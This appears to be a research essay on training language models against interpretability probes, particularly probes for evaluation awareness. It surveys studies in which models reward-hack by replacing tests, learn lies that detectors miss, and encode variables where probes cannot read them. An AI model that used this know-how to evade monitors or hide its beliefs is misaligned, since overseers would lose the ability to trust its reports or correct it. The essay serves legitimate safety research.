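The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model, but this figure depends on running the probes after training too. The probes flag claims as the model writes, the model drafts 32 responses to each flag, and the system inserts the one the probes rate best into the answer. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 come from the insertions' effect on the rest of the answer, 13 from the corrected claims themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. The trained model's answers contained about 63 checkable claims, the same as before training, so those 10 points did not come from saying less. The original model already hallucinated roughly 31% less when it was given the same flags and its own corrections were inserted.

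The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, not the model being trained. The copy processed the trained model's text, so the score depends on that text alone. $\nabla_\theta s$ is therefore exactly zero, and drift in the trained model's activations cannot by itself raise the score.

The probes still worked on the model after training. When Prasad and colleagues used the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's to choose among the 32 drafts, the rates of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed, although they checked this on only one training run. The probes that flag false claims also remained useful. On answers without insertions, 88% of their flags were correct, and the probes detected 61% of the false claims.

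Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probe, but acknowledge that further optimisation might change this. The task favoured this result because a model that does not know a fact can always withdraw the claim, which is honest and well rewarded. The same Gemini set-up also produced both the training labels and the measurements, so mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini could still have passed as successes, although the researchers audited the results by hand.

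A frozen copy is much less suitable for training a situational belief because it shows how the original model would interpret the text, not what the trained model believes. If training corrected the belief without changing the text, the reward would stay the same.

### When honesty pays

A model gains less from honesty when it often fails at the honest task. *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested probe rewards under these conditions. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to solve programming problems in an environment where a flaw let it replace the tests that graded its code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited this flaw, a behavior known as reward hacking, in about 79% of its answers.

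The researchers fitted a linear probe on the original model's activations, using problems held out from training. Whenever the probe flagged an answer, they subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, without passing any gradient through the probe. The model did not learn to hack in any of the three training runs, and the final hacking rate was 0%.

The probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. The researchers also took a perfect monitor and flipped some of its verdicts to lower its accuracy to 90%. This monitor did worse than the probe. The model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking.

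Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because it counts missed hacks and false alarms equally, while only missed hacks are profitable. Let $C$ be both the reward for a correct solution and the penalty, let $r$ be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and let $q$ be the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. If one ignores false alarms and the small reward for correct formatting, hacking pays on average when

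$$C(1-r)>Cq,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<1-q$$

On problems that the model solves 10% of the time, the monitor would have to catch at least 90% of hacks. One monitor in the study, another language model, was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, though the trained model's coding got worse.

Three runs per method are too few to establish that probe rewards are safe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each experiment ten times and found that most runs still learned to hack when the probe was trained on other kinds of data. Across monitors, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in the runs that learned to hack. The model's representations also shifted, even though the probe affected training only through the reward.

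The derivation shows only that no term targets such a shift, so one could still occur. A model rewarded for thousands of hacked answers may come to represent hacking as normal behaviour, which would lower a probe's reading without any pressure to hide. A developer who relies on the probe loses the warning whether the model is concealing its hacks or has come to represent them as normal, but the remedy may differ. In the second case, preventing the hacks early might also keep the probe working.

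In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when feedback from a lie detector produces honest models. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and fitted a linear detector on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The detector helped decide which answer in each pair to prefer. They assumed that inexpensive human raters prefer lies they do not notice, so an undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained a separate reward model on these preferences and used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning.

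If the detector caught a random share $r$ of all lies, a lie would earn $2(1-r)-r=2-3r$ on average, so lying would earn more than honesty only when the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. In the experiments, deception rose above 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, so the models must have come to favour lies that the detector tended to miss. The detector had read only the original model, so this preference came from selection among texts rather than from drift in the trained models' activations. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a trained model lied in only 8% of its responses.

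A strong KL penalty also kept the models honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, whereas with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies. Theory suggests why. For a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that the penalty keeps it close to. An undetected lie that earns 1 more than the truth becomes the likelier response only if its odds against the truth in the reference model exceed $e^{-1/\beta}$. That is about 1 in 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and 1 in 485 million for $\beta=0.05$. Real training programs scale rewards and penalties in different ways, so these figures do not apply directly to the experiment, but they show how quickly the protection weakens.

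Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The model doesn't generate its own answers during this training, so it gets no feedback on which of its lies succeed. These results all come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters that had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to improve with model size, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

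The KL penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. But in training against evaluation awareness, the reference model holds the belief the developer wants to change. Keeping the trained model's outputs close to the reference model's would also preserve any behaviour that depends on that belief.

### Keeping the reward away from beliefs

Even without a gradient through the probe, a reward can change the weights that compute the probed activation. Steven Byrnes's proposal in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* would prevent this by letting rewards train only a separate component for desires, which assigns a value to each thought or plan from the belief component. The interpretability tool that reads the beliefs can be anything that turns activations into a number, even, in principle, a team of researchers who study each activation for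 a week before scoring it.

Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the tool's accuracy. In a correction of 13 February 2026, he conceded that rewards could still strengthen an undetected deceptive plan, which is the effect of the reweighting term in the derivation. Prediction errors would neither create nor favour such a plan, but the reward would reinforce it if the system happened to try it, and might also reinforce steps towards it. Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than ordinary training of language models against a probe, because the reward cannot directly build the beliefs that a new deceptive plan would need.

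A commenter wondered whether human compassion is robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. Byrnes replied that this usefulness does not prevent training from making the tool fail. If that happened, the accurate model would still exist, but the tool would no longer detect it.

A language model has no separate component for beliefs. A crude substitute would be to freeze every layer up to and including the one the probe reads, and train only the later layers on the reward. The probed activation would then stay the same on any given text. But the later layers could still use that activation to form a different belief, and freezing much of the network would limit what the model could learn.

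Gradient routing offers more control by masking gradients during training so that particular data update only particular parts of a network (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024). A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using this method to apply probe-based rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but warned that such parameters may not exist and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to separate these parameters from the rest during pretraining, or they might be able to find an existing separation afterwards with interpretability tools. The reward could also still indirectly train the model against the probe.

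Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since shown that routing can help even when the monitor is imperfect. They added two sets of new parameters to a model. When the monitor flagged a response as cheating, training updated only one set, which the researchers removed after training. Unflagged responses updated both. A flag changed which parameters training updated but did not change the reward for the response.

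In an arithmetic task with Qwen3-8B, the monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. With an ordinary reward penalty, the model stopped using the detectable one and cheated in another way in about 26% of its responses. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the extra parameters, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers removed the same parameters after training without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of its responses.

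The method also relied on a second training environment in which cheating was impossible. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, the researchers had no such environment and did use a penalty from the monitor for part of the training. Their monitors read text, so the experiments don't show whether routing would protect a probe. The experiments also separate cheating from honest problem-solving, whereas Byrnes needs to separate desires from beliefs.

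Even if developers could build Byrnes's division into a language model, it would not let them set the model's beliefs about its situation, because under it the reward cannot change beliefs at all. Developers who kept to the division could still use the probe to find episodes in which the model believes the scenario is real, and reward good conduct in them. The model would still recognise tests as well as before.

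To change the belief itself, the developer would have to train the model through prediction, for instance on documents in which the desired claim is true. This training doesn't use a probe, so the developer could still use one to check the belief. But if the documents taught the model that nobody ever tests it, the next obvious test would be evidence against that belief.

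## Can a hidden belief be found after training?

However developers train a belief, they then have to check whether it has changed. The probe used in the training loss is the weakest check, because training rewards a low reading whether or not the belief changes. A high reading is more informative, because it means that training failed to lower even the reading it was meant to lower.

A probe fitted to the original model and kept out of the loss gives better evidence. If it still separates tests from real conversations, the model still encodes the difference in roughly the same place as before. If it no longer does, the belief may be gone, or it may lie along a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Even a probe kept out of the loss may stop working, because training against one measure of misbehaviour sometimes weakens others that weren't used in training.

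Developers can also fit a new linear probe to the finished model. This refit probe can find the information wherever it has moved, as long as a linear probe can read it there, but it can also appear to find a belief the model doesn't have. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 4,097 of them into two groups to match any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. The labels also record which prompts were tests, while the developer wants to know which prompts the model believes are tests. If a model registers the style of a benchmark but doesn't conclude that it is being tested, a refit probe can still use that style to tell tests from other prompts.

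Steering can show whether the information still affects behaviour, and removing a direction is more informative here than adding it. Adding the "this is a test" direction may make a model act as it does in tests even if, since training, it never enters that state on its own. If removing the direction changes what the model does in a test, and removing a random direction does not, the state was probably active and the behaviour depended on it.

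Developers can look for a hidden belief by watching the model in new situations, without identifying a direction in its activations. A model whose belief has changed should act on the new belief in tasks that training never covered. But good behaviour has many possible causes, and a model that still recognises tests may behave well in every situation a developer can construct.

### Three kinds of probe on one small model

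Wehner and Fritz used training, held-out and refit probes on the same models, although they studied toxicity rather than a model's beliefs about its situation. They chose a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training because the aligned version hardly ever gave toxic replies. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier labelled its responses as toxic or non-toxic. Each probe was trained on 500 labelled examples, using the model's layer 20 activations averaged over the tokens of each response.

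In the first set of experiments, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the responses with the lowest and highest toxicity scores, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The scores came from the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes. The probes affected training only through the choice of pairs, and no gradient passed through them.

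In the second set, the researchers trained the model to predict the toxic comments themselves and added a frozen probe's score to the loss. A developer might do this to train a model on unfiltered social media posts without making it more toxic. When the researchers used ten probes, they applied each in turn.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probe | AUROC, held-out probe | AUROC, refit probe |
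|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by text classifier | 0.11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs ranked by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe loss | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

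Before training, the share of toxic responses was 0.23 in the first set of experiments and 0.22 in the second. All three kinds of preference training reduced it. Surprisingly, toxicity became hardest to read in the model trained without a probe.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, because it needs them to tell the preferred response from the rejected one, while training on a text classifier's rankings does not. This explanation seems incomplete, because the model learns from pairs of texts in both cases, and telling toxic text from harmless text would help it with either kind of pair.

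Another possibility is that training with the classifier left mostly borderline cases. The same classifier labeled the responses for the probes, so those it still labeled toxic were ones this training had failed to remove. These may be hard for any probe to distinguish from the rest. If so, the AUROC of 0.770 reflects harder examples rather than concealment by the model.

The difference may also be partly noise. The researchers ran each experiment with one random seed and warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.15 amounts to four responses, which chance could easily produce. If the AUROCs also came from about 100 responses, only about 11 of the classifier-trained model's responses would have been toxic, and the value of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

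Training with the probe loss weakened the training probe only slightly. When one probe was used, it fell from 0.974 to 0.942, and a refit probe recovered to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses mostly fell together, as harmfulness scores did under a frozen probe. They also suspect that preference training harms probes less because it doesn't pass a gradient through the probe, and such a gradient lets the model evade the probe directly.

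However, the probe loss barely affected behaviour. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses to 0.35 with the probe loss and 0.38 without it, a difference of three responses. In a separate comparison, when the researchers averaged ten probes and raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000, the share went from 0.36 to 0.38. As in the harmfulness experiments, the refit probe's AUROC did not show whether the training had worked.

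Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether the training in their preference experiments removed the toxic reasoning or made the responses less toxic while leaving a toxic representation in place. The high AUROCs are compatible with both possibilities.

The held-out probes were also only partly independent. Ten probes trained on different samples had quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. But all ten were trained on the same layer with labels from the same classifier, so they would probably share any mistakes in those labels. Kokotajlo's rule forbids training on anything similar to the measures kept for checking, and under that rule a different direction would not be enough to make a probe a separate measure.

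### Does repeated refitting make a belief unreadable?

A new probe can find a hidden belief only if the belief is still readable. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda predicted that developers who keep refitting a probe and training against it will eventually be unable to probe the model. The September 2026 study *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after such training, and presents this as evidence against a categorical ban on using interpretability in training.

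These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that the commenter who disputed Nanda's prediction is right, and that each refit carries the same small risk $\varepsilon$ of making the belief unreadable, however many came before it. The chance that it is still readable after $n$ refits is

$$P(\text{readable after } n)=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each refit has a 1% risk of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is about 61% after 50 refits and 0.004% after 1,000. So the commenter could be right that the risk per refit never rises, and Nanda could still be right that the belief eventually becomes unreadable. The calculation assumes that rounds of training are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows that 50 successful refits are weak evidence about a much longer run. The September study refit its probes at every step for at most 50 steps. At the pace Nanda had in mind,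 one refit every hundred steps, 50 refits would take 5,000 steps.

The commenter also proposed that developers update the probe constantly, the opposite of Nanda's advice. The probe's gradient may then keep pointing at the property they care about, so the model would have less opportunity to move the representation. The September study's better results with updated probes offer some support for this.

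A further way to reconcile the two sides is a hypothesis, not a finding. What happens may depend on whether the model can do its task without the variable that the probe penalises. Suppose that doing without the variable would raise the task loss by $\Delta$, that encoding it where the probe cannot read it would cost $\kappa$, and that leaving it readable incurs a penalty of $\lambda p$. The model then has three options:

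$$\begin{aligned}\text{keep the variable readable:}\quad & \lambda p\\ \text{give it up:}\quad & \Delta\\ \text{hide it:}\quad & \kappa\end{aligned}$$

If training finds the option with the lowest loss, a strong penalty makes the model give up the variable when $\Delta<\kappa$ and hide it when $\Delta>\kappa$. Refitting the probe increases $\kappa$, because a simple shift or rotation of the activations no longer hides the variable. This helps if the model can do without the variable. If it can't, refitting may only push the model towards an encoding that new probes can't read either, as Nanda fears.

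In the September study, $\Delta$ was probably small. The loss did not reward the model for complying with harmful requests, so writing a dessert recipe instead did not increase the loss. $\Delta$ was large for a small network that could not do its task without the penalised variable, and that network learned to hide the variable from a refitted probe.

Wehner and Fritz's probe loss also fits the hypothesis. A model can hardly predict toxic comments without representing toxicity, so $\Delta$ was large. But the probe was frozen, so a small shift in the representation was enough to lower its reading, and a refit probe could still detect toxicity.

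These cases also differ in model size, length of training and the property studied, so they are weak evidence. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training the same network on two versions of a task, one that requires the variable and one that does not, using the same probe and refitting it on the same schedule. If the variable became unreadable equally often in both versions, the hypothesis would be wrong.

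### Testing how deeply a model holds a belief

Developers can use probes to look for a belief in a model's activations, but they have to know roughly what to look for. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a broader set of tests for facts that researchers have implanted in a model. These facts are about the world, such as the temperature for baking cakes, not about the model's own situation. But the tests address the same doubt about whether a model believes what researchers taught it or merely repeats it.

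The researchers tried to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs of varying plausibility. The most plausible were invented news events dated after the model's training data ends, and the least plausible was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive system prompt, a technique that edits facts directly in the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

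To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact matters but isn't mentioned. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F, 100 degrees above the usual temperature, should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for it when it estimates how much bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Models given the persuasive prompt and models trained on documents did this for most facts, but models whose weights were edited directly mostly did not.

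The two successful methods differed in how well the belief held up when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often dropped the belief, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless the claim was absurd. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

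In the third test, the researchers looked for signs that the model represented the implanted facts the way it represents ordinary knowledge. They trained a probe to distinguish true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false. This happened whether the facts were implanted with prompts or with documents, even though the model gave up the prompted beliefs when challenged. A probe can therefore give the same result for a genuine belief and for one the model will abandon under a little pressure.

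In a stricter version of this test, the researchers searched for any direction that would expose the implants. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and combined these with 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. Most of the false facts were detectable even after training on documents. The exceptions were the most plausible ones: all the invented events set after the model's training data ends and three of the five set before it.

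A model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can detect. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have been responding to that difference. Including true facts among the implants controls for some such differences, because a probe that only recognised implants would flag the true ones too.

Developers would have to adapt these tests before using them on a situational belief. The test for generality is the easiest to adapt. A model that really believes its email tool is live should take account of how recipients will react, including in tasks unlike those it trained on. The test for robustness needs more care, because a model's situation changes from one conversation to the next, and a good situational belief should change with the evidence. If a model keeps answering that it is in real use despite clear signs of a test,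 it holds the belief firmly but has learned the wrong thing. A better test would check that the model keeps its belief when pressured without evidence, then that it changes its belief when given evidence without pressure.

### When a test of belief becomes a training target

Like probes, the belief-depth tests become less trustworthy when a model is trained on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, encountered this problem when they tried to build a single model that believes whatever a developer writes inside a special tag in the system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

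The researchers counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. In a separate stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for meeting nearly the same criterion. They point out that the model could learn not to mention the tag without coming to believe the fact any more strongly. Their main measurements used other kinds of questions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

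They therefore added a check that had not been used in training. The Jacobian lens translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and the researchers used it to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained models, they came up about as rarely as for true facts, even after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the trained models were not privately rejecting the false fact. But the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss a judgment that the trained models encode differently.

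The behavioural tests were less favourable. The trained model gave up its beliefs under challenge more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, up to about 90% of responses acted on the fact, but never more than 20% did so without citing the prompt. A definition of belief that ignored whether responses cited the prompt would have counted this model as a success.

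Sutradhar and Roger also used the tag to tell models about their own situation, in scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. In these preliminary experiments, the tag did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt. The researchers measured only behaviour and do not claim that the models believed the text in the tag, since a model might act on it without believing it.

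### Conditions for training on internals

In July 2026, one researcher argued for replacing the blanket ban on training on a model's internals with a set of conditions. Starting from Kokotajlo's rule, the researcher added that developers should know how closely the measure they train on is related to the ones they keep for checking. The researcher also favoured using a probe's score as a reward without passing a gradient through the probe, keeping strong penalties for detected misbehaviour and for drifting from the original model, and choosing tasks in which training can easily find an honest solution.

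The last of these is close to the hypothesis about refitting, since a model gains little by hiding anything when an honest solution is easy. The September study suggests that the preference for rewards may be too strict. Its training passed gradients through the probes, and harmfulness and dishonesty still stayed readable, at least over a short run. Kokotajlo's rule is the hardest to satisfy, since developers need separate experiments to test whether two measures fail together.

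A probe reward cannot target the view of a prompt that a model forms before it writes anything, which is a drawback of preferring rewards when training situational beliefs. To change that view directly, developers would need a probe loss or an activation target, both of which send gradients straight into the activations.

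## Do results on harmfulness and honesty carry over to beliefs about being tested?

Nobody seems to have trained a model with a probe for evaluation awareness, or for any other situational belief, in the loss or reward. A search found no such experiments. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on harmfulness, toxicity and honesty, and from studies that read or steer evaluation awareness without training on it.

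The closest related study uses a probe to change a model's weights, but without training. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, fitted a linear probe for test awareness to each of three open reasoning models. They then took the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. In the model QwQ-32B, subtracting it cut the share of responses whose reasoning hinted at a test from 17.7% to 0.8% on the researchers' own prompts, and from 22.9% to zero on HarmBench. Adding it raised both shares above 50%.

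These figures count remarks, and a model's remarks may change without its belief changing. On the same prompts, the edits did not significantly change how often the models carried out harmful requests. Elsewhere the edits did change the models' behavior, but not in a consistent direction. On tasks with realistic details, for instance, editing Qwen3-32B towards unawareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful ones.

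The harmfulness experiments are a poor guide to situational beliefs for another reason. In the September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, a model penalized by the probe could always lower the loss by writing something else, such as a dessert recipe. But a model first judges whether it is in a test while reading the prompt, which it can't rewrite. A probe loss at that point falls only if the model represents the same text differently. The study's good results with updated probes are therefore much weaker evidence about changing how a model interprets what it reads than about changing what it writes.

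### Always deployed, or correct?

The harmfulness experiments used a constant target. A developer who wants a model to believe that it is always deployed would also use one, but making the model's belief correct requires a target that depends on whether the model is actually deployed.

The difference matters most for a frozen probe, which a model could satisfy in the earlier invented example by shifting both groups of activations by −3. The truth-tracking loss is a cross-entropy. With equally many tests at $z=+2$ and ordinary conversations at $z=-2$, its average is

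$$\begin{aligned}\text{before the shift:}\quad & \tfrac12\left[-\log\sigma(2)-\log(1-\sigma(-2))\right]=\tfrac12(0.127+0.127)\approx 0.13\\ \text{after the shift:}\quad & \tfrac12\left[-\log\sigma(-1)-\log(1-\sigma(-5))\right]=\tfrac12(1.313+0.007)\approx 0.66\end{aligned}$$

So the shift that defeats a constant target makes this loss five times as large. An upward shift of 3 would raise it by the same amount. Moving the information off the probe's direction altogether would raise it more, because a probe that outputs zero on every input has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

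This protection depends on the mix of training data. If tests make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, the loss after the shift is $1.313\pi+0.007(1-\pi)$, which is lower than the original 0.127 if $\pi$ is below about 9%. With tests at 1% of inputs, the shift would reduce the loss from 0.127 to 0.02. A developer who mixes a few tests into a large set of ordinary conversations would therefore come close to training on a constant target by accident.

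With a reasonable mix, a truth-tracking target rules out the easiest ways of defeating a frozen probe. It also rewards the model for keeping the belief readable, so the developer is less likely to lose the probe as a monitor. But it would probably make the model better at recognising tests, so it doesn't make them more informative.

A constant target can also be the belief that the model is always being tested. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment evaluations, argued in a forum comment that models which expect an evaluation all the time are "not that bad". In his view, the priority is that models can't distinguish tests from other inputs, and some suspicion in ordinary use is acceptable in exchange.

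Developers might instead leave the belief alone and train the model not to act on it. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post about a model Anthropic has since superseded, proposes training a model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to enforce the same behaviour in realistic ones. A commenter worried that this would teach the model to ignore signs of a test, which are true information about its situation. Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore a user's mistaken opinion, but then the model loses nothing it needs. If the training also covers the written reasoning, the model has to reason as though it had never seen the signs, and may learn to leave information it has out of its reasoning.

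The commenter suggested rewarding only the final action, so that the model could mention the sign without lowering its reward. According to another reply, the model might even then come to treat everything in training as a test. Its behaviour in training would then be consistent, so the training would have nothing left to correct.

Research on other cues suggests that consistency training has the same weakness as training toward a constant target. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to give the answers they would have given without a hint, even though 239 of the hints named the correct answer. The models followed hints less but did not learn which hints to follow. A model trained to ignore signs of a test might likewise ignore other evidence it needs about its situation.

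### A correct belief may be a probability

A truth-tracking target needs a label for every prompt, and a prompt often doesn't reveal whether it is a test. A coding question from a benchmark and the same question from a student who found it online can match word for word. The most accurate belief about such a prompt is a probability. If a share $q$ of prompts like it are tests and the probe's reading is $p=\sigma(s)$, the expected loss is

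$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad L'(p)=0\ \Longrightarrow\ p=q$$

For $q=0.3$, the loss is lowest at a reading of 0.3, where it is 0.61. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a calibrated belief even though each label is either 0 or 1. But a large model can get below 0.61 on its training prompts by memorising which ones came from a benchmark, which would teach it to recognise the developer's own tests.

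The right probability also depends on how common tests are. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{test}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{test})}{P(x\mid\text{real})}+\log\frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})}$$

Suppose a prompt is three times as likely to appear in a test as in real use. If half of the training inputs are tests, the correct probability that this prompt is a test is 75%. If only one input in a thousand is a test after release, the correct probability is 0.3%. The even mix that protects a frozen probe against a shift would therefore train the model to greatly overestimate the probability of a test after release. The developer can correct the probe's score by subtracting a constant (about 6.9 here), but the model's later layers would still use the uncorrected belief.

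A deployed model can also be under evaluation, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, so a probe fitted to prompts that contrast "test" with "deployment" mixes up whether the model is deployed with whether it is being evaluated. When they added a statement to the system prompt that their organism was deployed, it still printed the section sign in 97.9% of its answers on TruthfulQA, compared with 99.9% without the statement. When they stated instead that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.5%.

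Opposite claims about the situation can also have similar effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. Perhaps both framings lead models to expect consequences. If so, training these models to believe "this is real" instead of "this is graded" might hardly change what they do.

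Training data add another difficulty. When developers replay an old WildChat conversation with the label "not a test", no user is waiting for the answer. The label describes where the prompt came from, not what the model's response will cause now, so training would penalise a model for correctly recognising that it was in training.

### What the probes actually read

Before training on a probe, a developer has to establish that it detects the model's belief about being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, by Viliana Devbunova, casts doubt on this by showing that layout can have a large effect on a probe's output. When a language model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, the standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in formal academic language, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

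The probe trained on paired prompts, which separate layout from context, made this mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. But it may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts. All its deployment examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and all the casual evaluation examples came from a single dialogue dataset.

The standard probe may not have been wrong about the rewritten requests, either. A bare multiple-choice question looks like a test, so it is reasonable for a model to treat it as one. The 94.5% is an error rate if the probe is meant to detect where a prompt came from, but not necessarily if it is meant to detect what the model believes.

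Probes also give conflicting results on safety tests. Devbunova's two probes classed no HarmBench prompts as evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues' probe on a larger Llama model classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception-test scenarios as tests. The prompts were different, so both results could be right. But Nguyen and colleagues' probe also gave test-like readings to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. On some datasets, it gave more test-like readings to scripted conversations in which a model deceived someone than to honest ones. Training against this probe might change how a model represents deception or maths problems without changing its belief about being tested.

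To keep their probes from picking up on layout, Abdelnabi and Salem fitted them to the models' written reasoning. A judge model selected passages that suggested the writer suspected a test, such as a remark that the user might be checking its compliance, and passages that did not. The probes classified 92.7% to 95.4% of new passages correctly. In QwQ-32B, accuracy was about 95% when the probe was applied to the passage, but about 71% when it was applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be the remark about testing, in which case training against them would come close to training what the model says about being tested.

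Donnelly and colleagues made the most direct check, because their organism's section sign indicates which prompts it takes for tests. They fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen3.5-27B and tested whether readings from before the organism began reasoning predicted the sign. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66. The best version of the Jacobian lens did little better, at 0.72, and activation oracles did slightly worse, at 0.63.

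One direction, from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, had a median AUROC of only 0.49. Its single high score, 0.93, came from BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. Its prompts open with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

Yet the same direction worked best for steering. Adding it at six layers increased the section sign's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore change a belief without revealing whether the model holds that belief on a particular prompt. So one that passes a steering test may still be useless in a probe loss, which depends on accurate readings.

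The organism may explain some of the poor readings. Its sign appears mostly on the kinds of prompt that the original model describes as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), and not on those where the original model suspects the user's intentions (−0.09), so a probe that detected suspicion about a user would do badly here even if it worked well elsewhere. The probes also came from the original model, and the organism's training may have changed the representation.

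### A correct belief that the model does not use

Suppose a developer overcomes these problems and trains against a valid probe with a truth-tracking target until its readings are accurate on new prompts. The training can still fail, because the model may carry a correct signal that its behaviour ignores. In a simplified network, let $u$ be the part of the activation that the probe reads and $v$ a separate part that determines behaviour:

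$$z=u,\qquad \text{behaviour}=f(v),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{probe}}}{\partial v}=0$$

The loss pushes $u$ towards the correct label but doesn't directly train $v$. If $v$ still responds to signs of a test, the model will go on behaving differently in tests while the probe gives perfect readings, because the probe reads $u$, which the model doesn't use.

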